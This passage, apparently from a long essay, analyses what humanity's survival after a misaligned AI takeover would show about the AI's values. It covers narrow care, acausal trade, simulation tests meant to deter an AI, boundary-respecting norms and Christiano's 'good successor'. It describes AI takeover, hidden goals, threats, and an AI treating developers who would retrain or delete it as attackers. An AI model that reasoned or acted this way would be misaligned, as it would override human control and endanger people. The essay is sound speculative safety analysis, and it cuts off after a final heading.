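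If Habryka is right, an AI could have fairly humanlike values and still not spare anyone. It might replace existing people with beings it considered better and fill the galaxies with them. Sparing would then be weaker evidence of broadly humanlike values. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of AIs with such values would spare people, compared with 90% of AIs that care narrowly about existing humans. The second figure is higher because protecting existing humans is all that narrow care involves. With these figures, sparing would favour narrow care over broadly humanlike values by three to two.

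### An AI that spares everyone and shares nothing

Narrow care need not be distorted. A comment under Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describes an AI that leaves people alive and plausibly happy but gives them nothing more. Its values need only three numbers. Each living human it kills loses it 1 unit. A star that humans use, for whatever they like, gains it 10 units. A star that it uses for its own purposes gains it 1,000. It therefore maximises:

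−1 × (humans killed) + 10 × (stars humans use) + 1,000 × (stars the AI uses)

Killing 8 billion people would lose the AI 8 billion units, as much as it could gain from 8 million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system before it killed everyone. But giving humans a spare star would gain it only 10 units and lose it 1,000, so it would never do that. It would leave people what they need to stay alive and take the rest.

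This AI is coherent because it ranks every outcome by a single number, so its choices never contradict each other. It mildly likes what people do with stars and strongly dislikes killing people who already exist. Similarly, someone who buys a farm may keep the old dog that came with it because they couldn't bear to have it put down, and they may not want another dog. The neighbours can't infer from this what the new owner will plant.

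However, the commenter's numbers are too small to justify a realistic delay. On Ord's estimate of at least 10²¹ reachable stars, a month's delay loses the AI about 17 billion of them, about 2,000 times the 8 million it would give up. If the AI lost 1 unit for each person killed, it would accept a delay of only about twenty minutes. To accept a month, it would have to lose more than 2,000 units per person, so it would rather give up two stars than kill one person.

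That is a strong attachment, but the other two numbers stay the same. The AI would now give up 17 billion stars to keep people alive but would still not give them even one to use. So even if survivors learned that the AI had sacrificed a lot for them, they could not conclude that it cared about human flourishing anywhere else.

The survivors would also learn nothing about what the AI's own stars were for. It might fill them with happy minds, endless calculations or identical machine parts. As long as each star is worth 1,000 units to the AI, it treats the humans on Earth the same way, so sparing is equally probable in every case. The likelihood ratio between any two of these uses is therefore 1, and the survivors would have to keep their prior odds.

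### Whether training would produce so specific a concern

The commenter gave this explanation only about a 1% chance. It would require an AI to care about humans for their own sake, in a way that didn't go wrong once it became superintelligent. The commenter thought this would take a great deal of successful alignment, and that an AI aligned that well would not have taken over. If an AI that took over still had some human-related goal, the commenter expected it nearly always to lead to something like crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI's work.

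Carlsmith gives reasons to think the chance might be higher, though he was writing about how to prevent an AI takeover in the first place. He distinguishes motivations about outcomes from motivations about actions. An AI that wants as much human approval as possible is aiming at an outcome, and a slightly wrong idea of approval could lead it to the simulated flatterers. A rule against killing people concerns the AI's own actions, so the AI needs only to recognise killings and reject them. Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which he suspects needs a much less exact idea of a cat than making the most catlike image possible.

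If so, imperfect training might produce a workable rule against killing more easily than a workable goal of human flourishing. Developers also have good reason to train such a rule into their models. Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI whose rules forbid some routes to power will look for the nearest route that they don't forbid. An AI with a firm rule against killing might therefore seize power without killing anyone and still follow the rule afterwards. It would then behave much like the AI with three numbers, sparing everyone and using the stars for something else. This makes the commenter's 1% look too low, although the rule would have to cover indirect killing too, because an AI that refused to shoot anyone but didn't count boiling the oceans as killing could still cause most people's deaths.

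Such a concern would also have to last. In his notes, Greenblatt says that AIs on reflection would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the humans who happen to be alive. He was explaining why he doubts AIs will actively want people dead, but the point applies equally to wanting them alive. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that finds its niceness applies only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to people it can't see or by dropping it, and a small difference in how it reasons could decide which.

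If reflection usually widens or removes a narrow concern, people still alive long after the AI had finished reflecting would have some evidence that its care was broader. But people often keep a special attachment to a home town or a childhood friend after noticing that no general principle supports it. An AI might keep a similar attachment to existing humans, particularly if it had protected its values from change before it began to question them.

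## The view that sparing comes from trade or caution

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it expected to gain from it. Somebody might offer it something in exchange for sparing them, or it might worry about what would happen to it if it didn't.

People probably couldn't produce enough for a misaligned AI to gain by keeping them alive. Some hope they would be protected by comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns without trade, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours. But this assumes that Sylvania will go on existing, and Freedonia might gain more by seizing its land. Comparative advantage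 didn't save horses whose work was worth less than their hay. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make with it.

So the payment would have to come from someone else, who values humans and has something the AI wants.

### Aliens as buyers and as witnesses

Soares accepts that even an AI that kills everyone might scan people's brains first and store the scans in case it later meets aliens who would trade for them. Kind aliens might run the scans and give the people a small part of their own territory. Soares doesn't count this as a deal between humans and the AI, because the humans would have lost everything and would be relying on the aliens' competence and compassion.

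An AI hoping for a sale would have more reason to store scans of people than to preserve a living Earth, because scans need almost no upkeep. It would keep people alive only if it expected buyers to pay enough extra for living people. Some might, because a buyer who thinks a copy of a person is somebody else would have little use for scans.

An AI could also spare humanity because of how aliens might react if it didn't. In Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, expansionist civilisations are rare and young, and their light hasn't reached Earth yet. If the model is right, an AI from Earth should expect to meet some of them, and they may want to know how it treated its makers. They might take an AI that wiped out its makers for a ruthless maximiser and shut it out of alliances, or attack it. Even an AI that was unsure whether such aliens existed could spare people as a hedge, a policy sometimes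 called *preserve progenitors*.

How much this would move an AI depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions.

| Decision theory | What it recommends | When it favours sparing people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The action that causes the best results | While sparing people helps to bring about something the AI wants, such as peace with aliens |
| Evidential | The action that would be the best news about how things will turn out | If AIs that spare their makers tend to do well, though not if ruthless AIs tend to do better |
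| Functional or updateless | The action that works out best if every agent that reasons the same way also takes it | If the AI gains from living among similar AIs that show restraint |

The case for an AI preserving its makers is supposed to be strongest if its restraint is correlated with the restraint of every AI that reasons like it. But a misaligned AI has no reason to care whether some distant AI killed its own makers. It gains only if the reasoning that protects weak makers also protects AIs from stronger AIs, and it could easily adopt a rule that covers only its peers, just as people have often made peace with each other without extending the same protection to honey bees.

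Aliens would also find it hard to check from a distance whether the humans were well or only appeared to be. If faking a happy population takes fewer resources than keeping one, the AI could kill everyone and fake the records. Aliens who foresaw this might not ask about the humans at all. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that advanced AIs could inspect each other's minds instead, in which case they would not need to judge an AI by how it had treated humans. The usual reply is that an AI might refuse to let a stranger inspect its mind, because the stranger might be stronger and could exploit what it saw.

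Even well-verified survival would be weak evidence about an AI's other values, because sparing people takes so little. A billionaire who gives a small sum to charity doesn't show much generosity. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, and a good reputation is worth a thousandth, then a ruthless AI will spare them too. The aliens would learn almost nothing from an AI that had spared people, though they would learn something from one that hadn't. The survivors on Earth would learn just as little, because any AI that wanted to look trustworthy would have spared them, whatever it planned to do with the galaxies.

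An AI that gave people much more than survival would send a stronger signal. But observers could still conclude only that it valued its reputation that highly or that it was generous, and they would need some other way to tell which.

### Keeping the option open

An AI might also spare people without having a particular use for them, because killing them is irreversible and an AI that has just taken over may not yet know what it will want. It might someday need humans for a trade or as data. Several writers have suggested that superintelligences would study their own origins to work out what sorts of aliens they might meet, and living humans would be part of the evidence.

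This motive needs only a small chance of a large benefit. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, a one in a million chance of increasing those resources by a hundredth would justify it. But scans and a good archive would preserve much of that chance without keeping people alive. The motive also weakens as the AI learns more. After a few million years of exploring, it might be confident that nobody would ever ask about humans. It would then have no reason to keep them, unless it had already committed to doing so.

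Caution also gives the AI a reason to kill people, because they might build a rival or side with an alien one. If Christiano is right that a powerful AI could guard against them with very few resources, it would usually be safer to hold off on killing them. Still, an AI acting only from caution might leave people under tight control, with barely enough to live on.

### Buyers in other branches of history

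Whoever trades with the AI for humanity's survival could be somewhere the AI can't reach. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and humans in some branches may have built an AI that shares their values. Those humans might want to save their counterparts in other branches.

The misaligned AI and the successful humans are in different branches and can't send each other anything, but they could still make an *acausal trade*, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and values them equally in every branch. If the humans predict that such an AI would spare people, they turn some of their own planets into paperclips, and otherwise they don't. An AI that works out this policy can get more paperclips in total by leaving people alone.

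The price depends on how common the successful branches are. Let p be their share of the total, c the fraction of its resources that each misaligned AI gives up, and r the fraction that the successful humans pay. If all the branches have equal resources and the AI's values are scope-sensitive, the AI gains when

p × r > (1 − p) × c, or r > c × (1 − p) / p

A month's delay loses the AI about one part in 60 billion, going by Ord's figures. The humans would then have to pay slightly more than this:

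| Share of branches where humans succeed | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 7 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 60 |

Greenblatt thinks a trading partner could offer enough resources in exchange for sparing humanity. He guesses that evolved species, or successors that share their values, control about half of all resources, care a lot about not being exterminated, and would often give up a moderate amount to save themselves or other species. Even if they controlled only a thousandth of all resources, he thinks they could probably prevent the worst of the killing.

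Soares objects to the idea that decision theory by itself would make an AI generous. An agent that uses functional decision theory cooperates when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If it plays against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it takes whatever it can, because the rock will do the same thing regardless of what the agent does. Soares thinks the humans who release a misaligned AI will be like the rock, because they can't see into its mind well enough to release it only if it would later share the universe. The AI therefore has nothing to gain by sharing. And if humans could read its mind that well, they could probably have built an aligned AI instead.

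This is a strong argument against a deal with the humans who built the AI. It doesn't apply to a buyer who can predict the AI accurately and compensates it only if it keeps its side of the deal. The successful branches might contain such a buyer.

### Simulations that test the AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi turns the same trade into a test the AI might be taking. Rolf Nelson proposed an earlier version of the idea on a message board in 2007, and Nick Bostrom mentions it briefly in his book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

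Matolcsi imagines that humans succeed at alignment, spread through much of the universe, and use a little of what they gain to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated societies, the humans test it by watching what it does. To pass, it must stop other dangerous AIs from appearing without otherwise harming people. It must also rewrite itself so that it and its successors will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. The humans reveal themselves to an AI that passes and give it ten real planets, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

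An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these tests. Suppose it assigns probability q to being in a test, and that sparing people would gain it ten planets in a test but lose it one planet if its world is real. Then it expects to gain 10 × q planets and lose 1 − q, so it should spare people whenever q is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi accepts that the AI's real loss might come from the delay, and that this would be much larger than the loss of a planet. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory in the meantime. He thinks enough people alive today care about their families' survival to offer around a ten-millionth in trade.

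The AI also has to believe that its simulators would reward mercy. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species like humanity are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in Earth's history, and that humans have already written down the reward they would offer. Soares also argues that an AI would recognise reality by the vast computing power available there, which no human simulation could match. That seems right for simulations run with present technology, but not for those run by an intergalactic civilisation, which could if necessary build a real planet under a dome of fake stars.

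A commenter pointed out that, after winning, an AI could run its own simulations that reward its younger self for ignoring humans. It could run far more of them than the few successful humans could, because it would have far more resources. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources and that the rewards given to the AIs inside them matter more. Some humans would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth, and he doubts that an AI with scope-sensitive values would offer as much to counter them.

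Matolcsi and Soares both think the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that adds up paperclips across all worlds, because it would care only about the total payment. Matolcsi wants to run the simulations anyway because the first AI to take over might not reason like that. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives some support for this caution. Agents with acausal decision theories may do best by their own standard of expected value, but that doesn't mean they acquire more resources than other agents. The AI that wins power could therefore ignore payments in other branches but still worry that someone is testing it, or it could dismiss both ideas. Matolcsi notes that many people are shrewd at politics but would never give up anything real because of an argument about simulations.

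### Whether the successful branches could pay

Soares and Matolcsi disagree mainly about how many branches humanity succeeds in. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches. Soares compares this to how people might put the odds that something can exceed the speed of light above one in a billion, but don't expect one photon in every billion to do so. He thinks it is probably already settled that nearly all branches from the present end the same way, but nobody knows whether that is success or failure.

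If humanity is doomed, the branches where the same people survive could be extremely rare. Soares used a share of 1 in 2⁷⁵, the chance of 75 fair coins all landing heads, as the point at which the survivors couldn't buy even one star with everything they had. A month's delay loses the AI billions of stars, so by the formula above, the survivors would become unable to compensate it at a share of about 1 in 2³⁶, or 36 coins.

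Matolcsi finds such numbers hard to believe. A war over Taiwan could halt chip production, and many other accidents could help or hurt. If chance events barely affected the outcome, he says, one person's work on AI safety would barely affect it either, because an illness or a scandal can easily end a career. Another participant supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by just one in ten billion. A slight quantum difference around his conception could have prevented his birth or produced someone equally useful, so chance must affect the outcome by vastly more than 1 in 2⁷⁵.

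This is a good argument against the extreme figure, but it doesn't show that humans could trade on acceptable terms. If they succeed in only one branch in ten billion, they would have to give up about a sixth of everything they own for a month's delay. The participant who made the argument conceded that such odds would make trade difficult.

Going further back in time improves the odds. Soares agrees that small changes fifty years ago would have led to different people being born, and that some of those populations might do much better. But they would care less about us, because we would be different people from them, and they would have many more doomed populations to save. The broadest version is a sort of insurance pool in which all evolved species agree to rescue each other. Soares expects high premiums, because alignment may be hard for everyone and the members would tend to fail together.

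The survivors would also have to guess what to offer, since one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that they could simulate how such AIs arise and divide the offered resources according to how often each goal appears. Each kind of AI would then receive its fair share, and the total offered would stay the same. Soares at first thought the survivors' guesses would be too vague to match the AIs that really exist. He withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi privately tried to settle the terms of a bet. He accepted that AIs would do better on the whole by taking the offer, provided that they couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated.

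Soares still thinks the simulation is an unnecessary complication. Rather than hide from an AI and pay it two stars for giving one to its makers, aliens could openly buy the makers for one star and give them the other. This makes it easier to see who is paying. People who say they would rescue a doomed alien species rarely add the condition that it would have done the same for them. Soares therefore expects buyers to act more from whim than under an agreement, and thinks any future they bought for humans would more likely be weird than nice. He conceded that the share of buyers acting under an agreement isn't vanishingly small.

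It is also unclear whether the successful humans would keep their word. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he fears that, once his friends are safe, he might decide that ten planets are too much to give for one. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour the vow if the child had asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. He adds that even a 50% chance that the humans keep their word would be enough to persuade the AI.

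Overall, the trade looks feasible if humans or similar species succeed fairly often, and hopeless if they almost never do.

### What bought survival says about the galaxies

Matolcsi's deal covers only the Earth. An AI that commits to not harming the people there can do what it likes with the rest of the universe. A paperclip maximiser would accept the offer for the same reason as an AI that wanted to fill the galaxies with music. So people who survived because of such a deal would learn very little from it about the AI's own goals.

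Survivors might learn a little about the AI's other values, because some AIs would be hard to trade with. Matolcsi would happily give ten planets to an AI that wanted paperclips, and would tolerate giving them to one that wanted to keep rats on heroin, but not to one that planned an atrocity. He would look for a substitute, such as robot foxes for an AI that loved fox-hunting, but some AIs might refuse every substitute he could accept. Those AIs would have no reason to spare anyone, so survival would be slight evidence that the AI didn't have the very worst goals.

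An AI with modest goals, such as surviving or finishing some large but limited task, might give up much more than the Earth. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to hand power to a successor that shares human values, with a guarantee of its own protection. In his simulations, an AI that did so would be certain to get what it wanted. One that only spared the Earth would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed people needlessly would have at most a 25% chance. The same worry about simulators could then save the galaxies too. But if the AI kept power for itself, survivors would know that it hadn't taken this offer.

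If an AI spares humanity as part of a trade, that also suggests that it makes deals and that someone who values humans has something it wants. Greenblatt has guessed that perhaps half the value of a universe under misaligned AI control would come from acausal trade, and half from the AI's own aims. If he is right, learning that an AI trades would be a reason to expect more value from the galaxies it controls, even if its own aims were worthless.

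Survival alone would be only modest evidence that the AI trades. Suppose, for illustration, that half of misaligned AIs trade, and that 90% of those spare people, compared with 50% of the others. Learning that people had survived would then raise the chance that the AI trades from 50% to about 64%. If the value from trade rises in proportion to that chance and the rest stays the same, the expected value of the whole universe goes up by about 14%.

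Even that may be too much, because someone who pays for human survival might not pay for anything else.

### Why buyers might stop at survival

Matolcsi says that trading for humanity's survival is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, because it uses up several planets in one branch to save a single planet in another. He would make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He cares about these particular people, and creating new people elsewhere would not replace them.

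His proposed payments reflect this. He would give ten planets for leaving people alone, and up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He would pay two if the AI killed everyone but ran them as uploads, and nothing for a happy civilisation in the next galaxy.

Soares explains why a buyer might not want such a trade. Successful humans could trade half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of flourishing in the AI's branch, but they could have the same amount of flourishing in their own branch without the trade. Good civilisations take the fewest resources to build where an aligned AI already runs things. Even buyers who want to rescue dead humans might prefer to recreate them in a simulation in their own branch rather than deal with the AI.

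A buyer can get through trade mainly what they value much more than the AI does. Human survival is a good example, since somebody who cares about the people on Earth might value their lives far more than the quarter of a galaxy the AI would lose by delaying a month. But if the buyer wanted a galaxy full of happy strangers, the AI would want roughly a galaxy's worth of paperclips in return. A buyer who trades for human survival therefore won't necessarily trade for that galaxy too.

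Buyers might still offer the AI resources to change what it was already doing in ways that barely set back its goals. Suppose it runs its factories with minds that suffer, and switching to minds that don't would make them 1% less efficient. A buyer could prevent a galaxy's worth of suffering by giving the AI about a hundredth of a galaxy. Matolcsi suggests something like this for AIs with terrible plans. Even a total utilitarian might give a lot for a promise not to do the worst things, so this kind of trade could attract buyers who wouldn't give anything to save the Earth.

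Buyers could also care unequally about different universes. If a distant civilisation cared more about what happened in this universe than the local AI did, and the AI cared more about the distant one, each could gain by serving the other's aims in its own universe. Greenblatt thinks most of the value might come from such differences. They would give a buyer a reason to trade for large projects, but human survival is little evidence that they exist, because it takes so little of the AI's resources that even a buyer with no special interest in this universe might trade for it.

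The AI might also follow rules that no single buyer had set. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that very powerful civilisations, simulators or gods probably exist somewhere, and may share norms about how others should behave. They could influence an agent in a place they can't reach by helping or harming what it cares about in places they control. Bostrom gives humans reasons to build an AI that respects such norms, but a misaligned AI could also follow them out of prudence. The norms might let it use only part of its resources for its own purposes, which would directly affect what it does with the galaxies. But nobody knows what the norms would require, or whether they would protect humans.

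### Trade and threats

An AI that deals with distant agents might also do harm in those dealings. In the exchange where Greenblatt gave his guess, another participant said the expected value of a universe under misaligned AI control was more likely negative. This participant worried that such an AI would compete with better civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. They also feared *commitment races*, in which each agent rushes to bind itself to a demand or threat before the other does.

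Greenblatt expects trade to create more value than threats destroy, since carrying out a threat wastes resources. He thinks an agent could avoid most commitment races by promising that, once it understands the matter, it will act as if it had followed a reasonable policy from the start. He guesses that extortion would capture at most 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much he cares about them, and that the gains from trade might be worth about 10% of the value of this universe, but he says he is wildly uncertain about both numbers.

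The wastefulness of conflict is part of the reason to hope that clever agents will avoid it, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that wastefulness isn't enough. Conflict always leaves the parties worse off than some agreement they could have made, but an agent must choose its strategy before it knows how others will respond. A strategy that sometimes ends in a ruinous fight can still be its best choice at that point.

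The other participant added that this universe may be small compared with everything else, so most of the good or harm that a civilisation does could come from its influence elsewhere. If a misaligned AI's influence elsewhere was harmful, the harm could outweigh any good that trade achieved here. Greenblatt replied that a small universe would have little influence as well as little value, because others would normally change their behaviour only in proportion to how much they cared about what happened here. Its influence would be large only if they cared unusually much about this universe.

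Survivors couldn't tell from their own survival whether someone had offered the AI something in exchange for sparing them or had threatened it with a loss if it didn't. Soares thinks a sensible AI would ignore threats, because giving in would invite more of them, and Matolcsi designed his offer so that even an AI that refused it would be no worse off than if it had never existed. But if an AI did respond to threats, agents who wanted something terrible built in the galaxies could threaten it too.

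## The view that sparing shows respect for existing agents and not shared goals

An AI that expected nothing in return and wasn't fond of people could still believe that it shouldn't kill or coerce anyone who already exists. This norm about how to treat others would be separate from its plans for what to build. People and any aliens the AI met would survive, but it would use the empty parts of the universe for projects that neither cared about.

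Carlsmith describes a norm of this sort in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith asks how humans should treat AIs with different values and leaves open whether AIs would be nice in return. But an AI could follow the same norm towards humans.

### Niceness and boundaries

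Carlsmith points out that an agent could want good things for the galaxies and still kill the people already here. A total utilitarian with enough power would kill everyone, at least in theory, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure.

He thinks niceness holds most people back, and he describes it as responding directly to the preferences of the agents one deals with. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. He borrows an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine that very slow aliens had trapped him in a computer. The aliens practise something like factory farming, and Fridman wants their world to be different. Fridman agreed that he still wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out.

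So far this is close to Christiano's kindness, but Carlsmith adds boundaries. He pictures the world as divided into areas that belong to different agents, such as their bodies, homes and countries. Some norms, such as those that forbid theft and require consent, govern dealings between areas. *Meddling preferences* are about what other people do inside their own areas. A liberal may think a neighbour wastes every evening collecting stamps and still not interfere.

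He then imagines a sect of kind, scrupulously law-abiding humans who spend most of their money on paperclips, which they like and stack in their backyards. They are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they come to own most of the economy through fair, fully informed trades. They always respect everyone's rights, and other people keep secure and ample backyards, but most of the universe still becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of loss from murder, more like losing a race to settle empty land.

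### The boundary-respecting paperclip maximiser

Suppose an AI makes as many paperclips as it can while following a rule never to kill, rob or coerce an existing agent. The rule limits which actions the AI will consider, so no number of extra paperclips can justify an exception.

This AI would let people live, but it would have to decide what belongs to them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that people already dispute whether new housing wrongs the neighbours by blocking their sunlight. An AI building a Dyson sphere would face the same dispute. If people have a right to their usual sunlight, it must leave a gap in the sphere for Earth. If they have a right only to their bodies and homes, it could block the Sun and provide artificial light. In either case, it would probably treat the asteroids as unclaimed.

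The AI would leave inhabited alien worlds alone, but it would turn all of an empty galaxy into paperclips because there is nobody there to wrong. Even if it found a million civilisations and left each of them a whole galaxy, it would give up only one in 20,000 of the galaxies that Ord thinks are reachable. It might leave a young species only one star, and all the others would be taken by the time that species was ready to expand.

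A rule like this also makes the size of an AI's sacrifice weaker evidence of how much it values people. If an AI weighs people's lives against its other aims, a larger sacrifice shows that it values those lives more. But a paperclip maximizer with an absolute rule against killing would give up half the cosmic endowment rather than kill one person, and would still use the other half only to make paperclips.

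Carlsmith notes that some ethical views let an agent break such a rule once enough is at stake, and that the gains from remaking the universe could easily be enough. A month's delay would lose the AI about two stars for each person alive, so an AI willing to break its rule for one star per person would kill everyone to avoid the delay.

### Whom else the norm would protect

An AI that respects existing agents in general should treat others differently from one that cares only about existing humans:

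| What the AI deals with | Narrow care for existing humans | Respect for existing agents |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | Protects them, perhaps against their wishes | Leaves them alone, or helps on their terms |
| Alien civilisations | Removes them if they are in the way | Leaves them their territory |
| Animals | Keeps the ones people need or love | Spares any that it counts as agents |
| Other AIs | Deletes them when convenient | Lets the peaceful ones keep running |
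| Empty galaxies | Uses them for its own goals | Uses them for its own goals |

The row for animals is the least certain. Carlsmith doubts that consciousness is the right test for who deserves respect. He leans towards agency and cognitive sophistication, but admits that this is hand-waving, and he doesn't settle whether wild animals have a right to their territory. He is clearer about AIs, and thinks that if humans ever decide who gets a say in the future, they should probably include sophisticated AIs already living among them, because "they aren't human" is a poor reason to leave anyone out. For an AI that reasoned the same way, "they aren't AIs" would be just as poor a reason to leave out humans.

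Survivors could look for some of these differences soon after a takeover. If, for illustration, 80% of AIs that respect existing agents would leave harmless rival AIs running, compared with 20% of those with narrow care, finding the rivals still running would favour respect over narrow care by four to one. It would be much weaker evidence against broadly humanlike values or cooperation for gain, since an AI with either might also spare the rivals.

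How far the norm extends may depend on where it came from. *Niceness is unnatural* describes one possible origin, which Soares rejects, in which a young mind surrounded by other agents may have few ways to succeed except by learning to treat them well. A norm with that origin might cover anyone the AI has to deal with. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests another origin, in which people constantly simulate each other to get along, and doing what they expect someone to want often feels good in itself, even if that person is a stranger. AIs also have to simulate humans to follow instructions well, so they might acquire a similar drive, but they would have had no practice at simulating aliens. An AI whose respect came from this source might be considerate to everyone on Earth and careless of everyone else, which would look much like narrow care.

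### Why such an AI would have taken power

An AI that respected boundaries would seem unlikely to take over in the first place. Carlsmith groups violently overthrowing a government with murder and theft as violations of the same basic norms. Anyone who thinks the AI spared humans out of respect has to explain why it broke one of those norms and kept the others.

Perhaps the AI's norm covers people's lives and homes but not political control. Conquerors have often taken over a country's government and let the villagers keep their fields and their religion. An AI might likewise treat control of the future as open to competition. Such a norm would be much narrower than Carlsmith's niceness, because an AI that responded directly to what people wanted would have noticed that they wanted to stay in charge.

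The takeover might also have been gradual. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described humans slowly losing control until they could no longer reverse the process. Each step could look like a fair exchange, because companies and governments would be handing over decisions that AIs made better. But if the AIs had gained power only through deals that they largely kept, Greenblatt wouldn't call it a takeover. And Carlsmith's paperclip-lovers never deceive the people they trade with, whereas a misaligned AI would probably have hidden its goals. So a gradual takeover fits a norm against force better than a norm that also requires informed consent.

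Or the AI may have thought it was defending itself. Carlsmith observes that people are allowed to do things to an attacker that would otherwise be wrong. To an AI, developers who planned to delete or retrain it might look like attackers, and Fridman's imaginary escape from the computer resembles an AI's escape from its makers. Under this explanation, the norm remains intact, but people would be safe only until the AI next saw them as a threat.

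Even with these explanations, the norm is probably less common among AIs that take over than among misaligned AIs in general. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that an agent with no real respect for norms can follow them while that helps its reputation, then drop them when it can get away with it. Suppose half of misaligned AIs have the norm, and that it makes them a tenth as likely as the others to take over. Then only one in eleven AIs that take over will have it. If 95% of the AIs with the norm spare people, and half of those without it do, learning that people survived raises the chance that the AI has the norm from 9% to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but any norm that strongly discourages takeovers will be rare among the AIs that take over.

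### Christiano's good successor

In a 2018 essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano asks whether an AI's willingness to cooperate could be a reason to accept its rule. He is mostly concerned with distant stars and galaxies rather than Earth. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's rule must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's.

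In this essay he compared AIs to an automated PepsiCo rather than to children, to warn against assuming that most of them would qualify. He allows that maximising profit, or some garbled version of it, might be valuable in itself, and that developers might never build an AI like a corporation, but he finds neither claim obvious. He also says that neither the comparison with children nor the one with a corporation is remotely accurate. But the corporate analogy suits a boundary-respecting AI rather well, since a company can honour every contract and still care only about profit.

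He also thinks compassionate people may confuse two questions. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises them as whether an AI can suffer in ways that deserve moral concern and whether its preferences are morally desirable. Someone could owe an AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it control of the universe.

But Christiano disagrees with people who think no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He reasons from the golden rule that he should help people who could never repay him, largely because he would want the same from them if their positions were reversed, and he feels similarly about aliens. Humans have power over any AI they might build simply because they got here first. If alignment is hard, he suggests, a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien AI than to risk extinction by keeping control. He would find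 this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as humanity. Since it almost certainly wouldn't, he finds the matter confusing.

To develop the argument, he imagines a deliberately impractical way to build an AI:

1. Humans simulate an Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own.
2. They test whether that civilisation, in their position, would hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction.
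3. If it would, they show it the real world and give it control.

If every civilisation did this, they would all swap homes, which seems better than each of them accepting a 10% risk of extinction. The test is meant to stop some civilisations from keeping their own planet and taking another as well. A commenter added that the test must also check whether a candidate is selective, because one that would hand power to anybody could give it to a selfish civilisation.

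Christiano thinks even a purely self-interested civilisation might cooperate, because it, like the AI in Matolcsi's tests, might be in a simulation that rewards generosity. He calls the plan "completely insane" and concedes that such cooperation depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions and on whether a civilisation could look nice and then defect.

A misaligned AI that spared humanity would not have passed this test, because passing requires a civilisation to be willing to give up control of its whole future to someone else. The AI took control from its makers, and sparing them meant giving up perhaps a month.

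Even an AI that would pass might do nothing good with the nearby galaxies. Another commenter distinguished successors that are directly good, because of what they do here, from those that are indirectly good, because handing them control here leads others to give control to aligned AIs elsewhere. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction blurry. If the benefit is indirect, people could have reason to be content with an AI's rule even if it filled every galaxy they could see with paperclips.

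Christiano bases his hope for the successor's own goals mostly on its origins. A civilisation that evolved much as humans did probably has goals worth something, and he doubts that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller, would change that. The test for cooperation is meant to keep the exchange fair. Developers produce today's AIs very differently, through training, so one that behaved well would still lack the shared origin his argument needs.

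Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align them. He said that with more thought, his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%. He still strongly preferred to build an aligned AI, which would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

### Good ends or good manners

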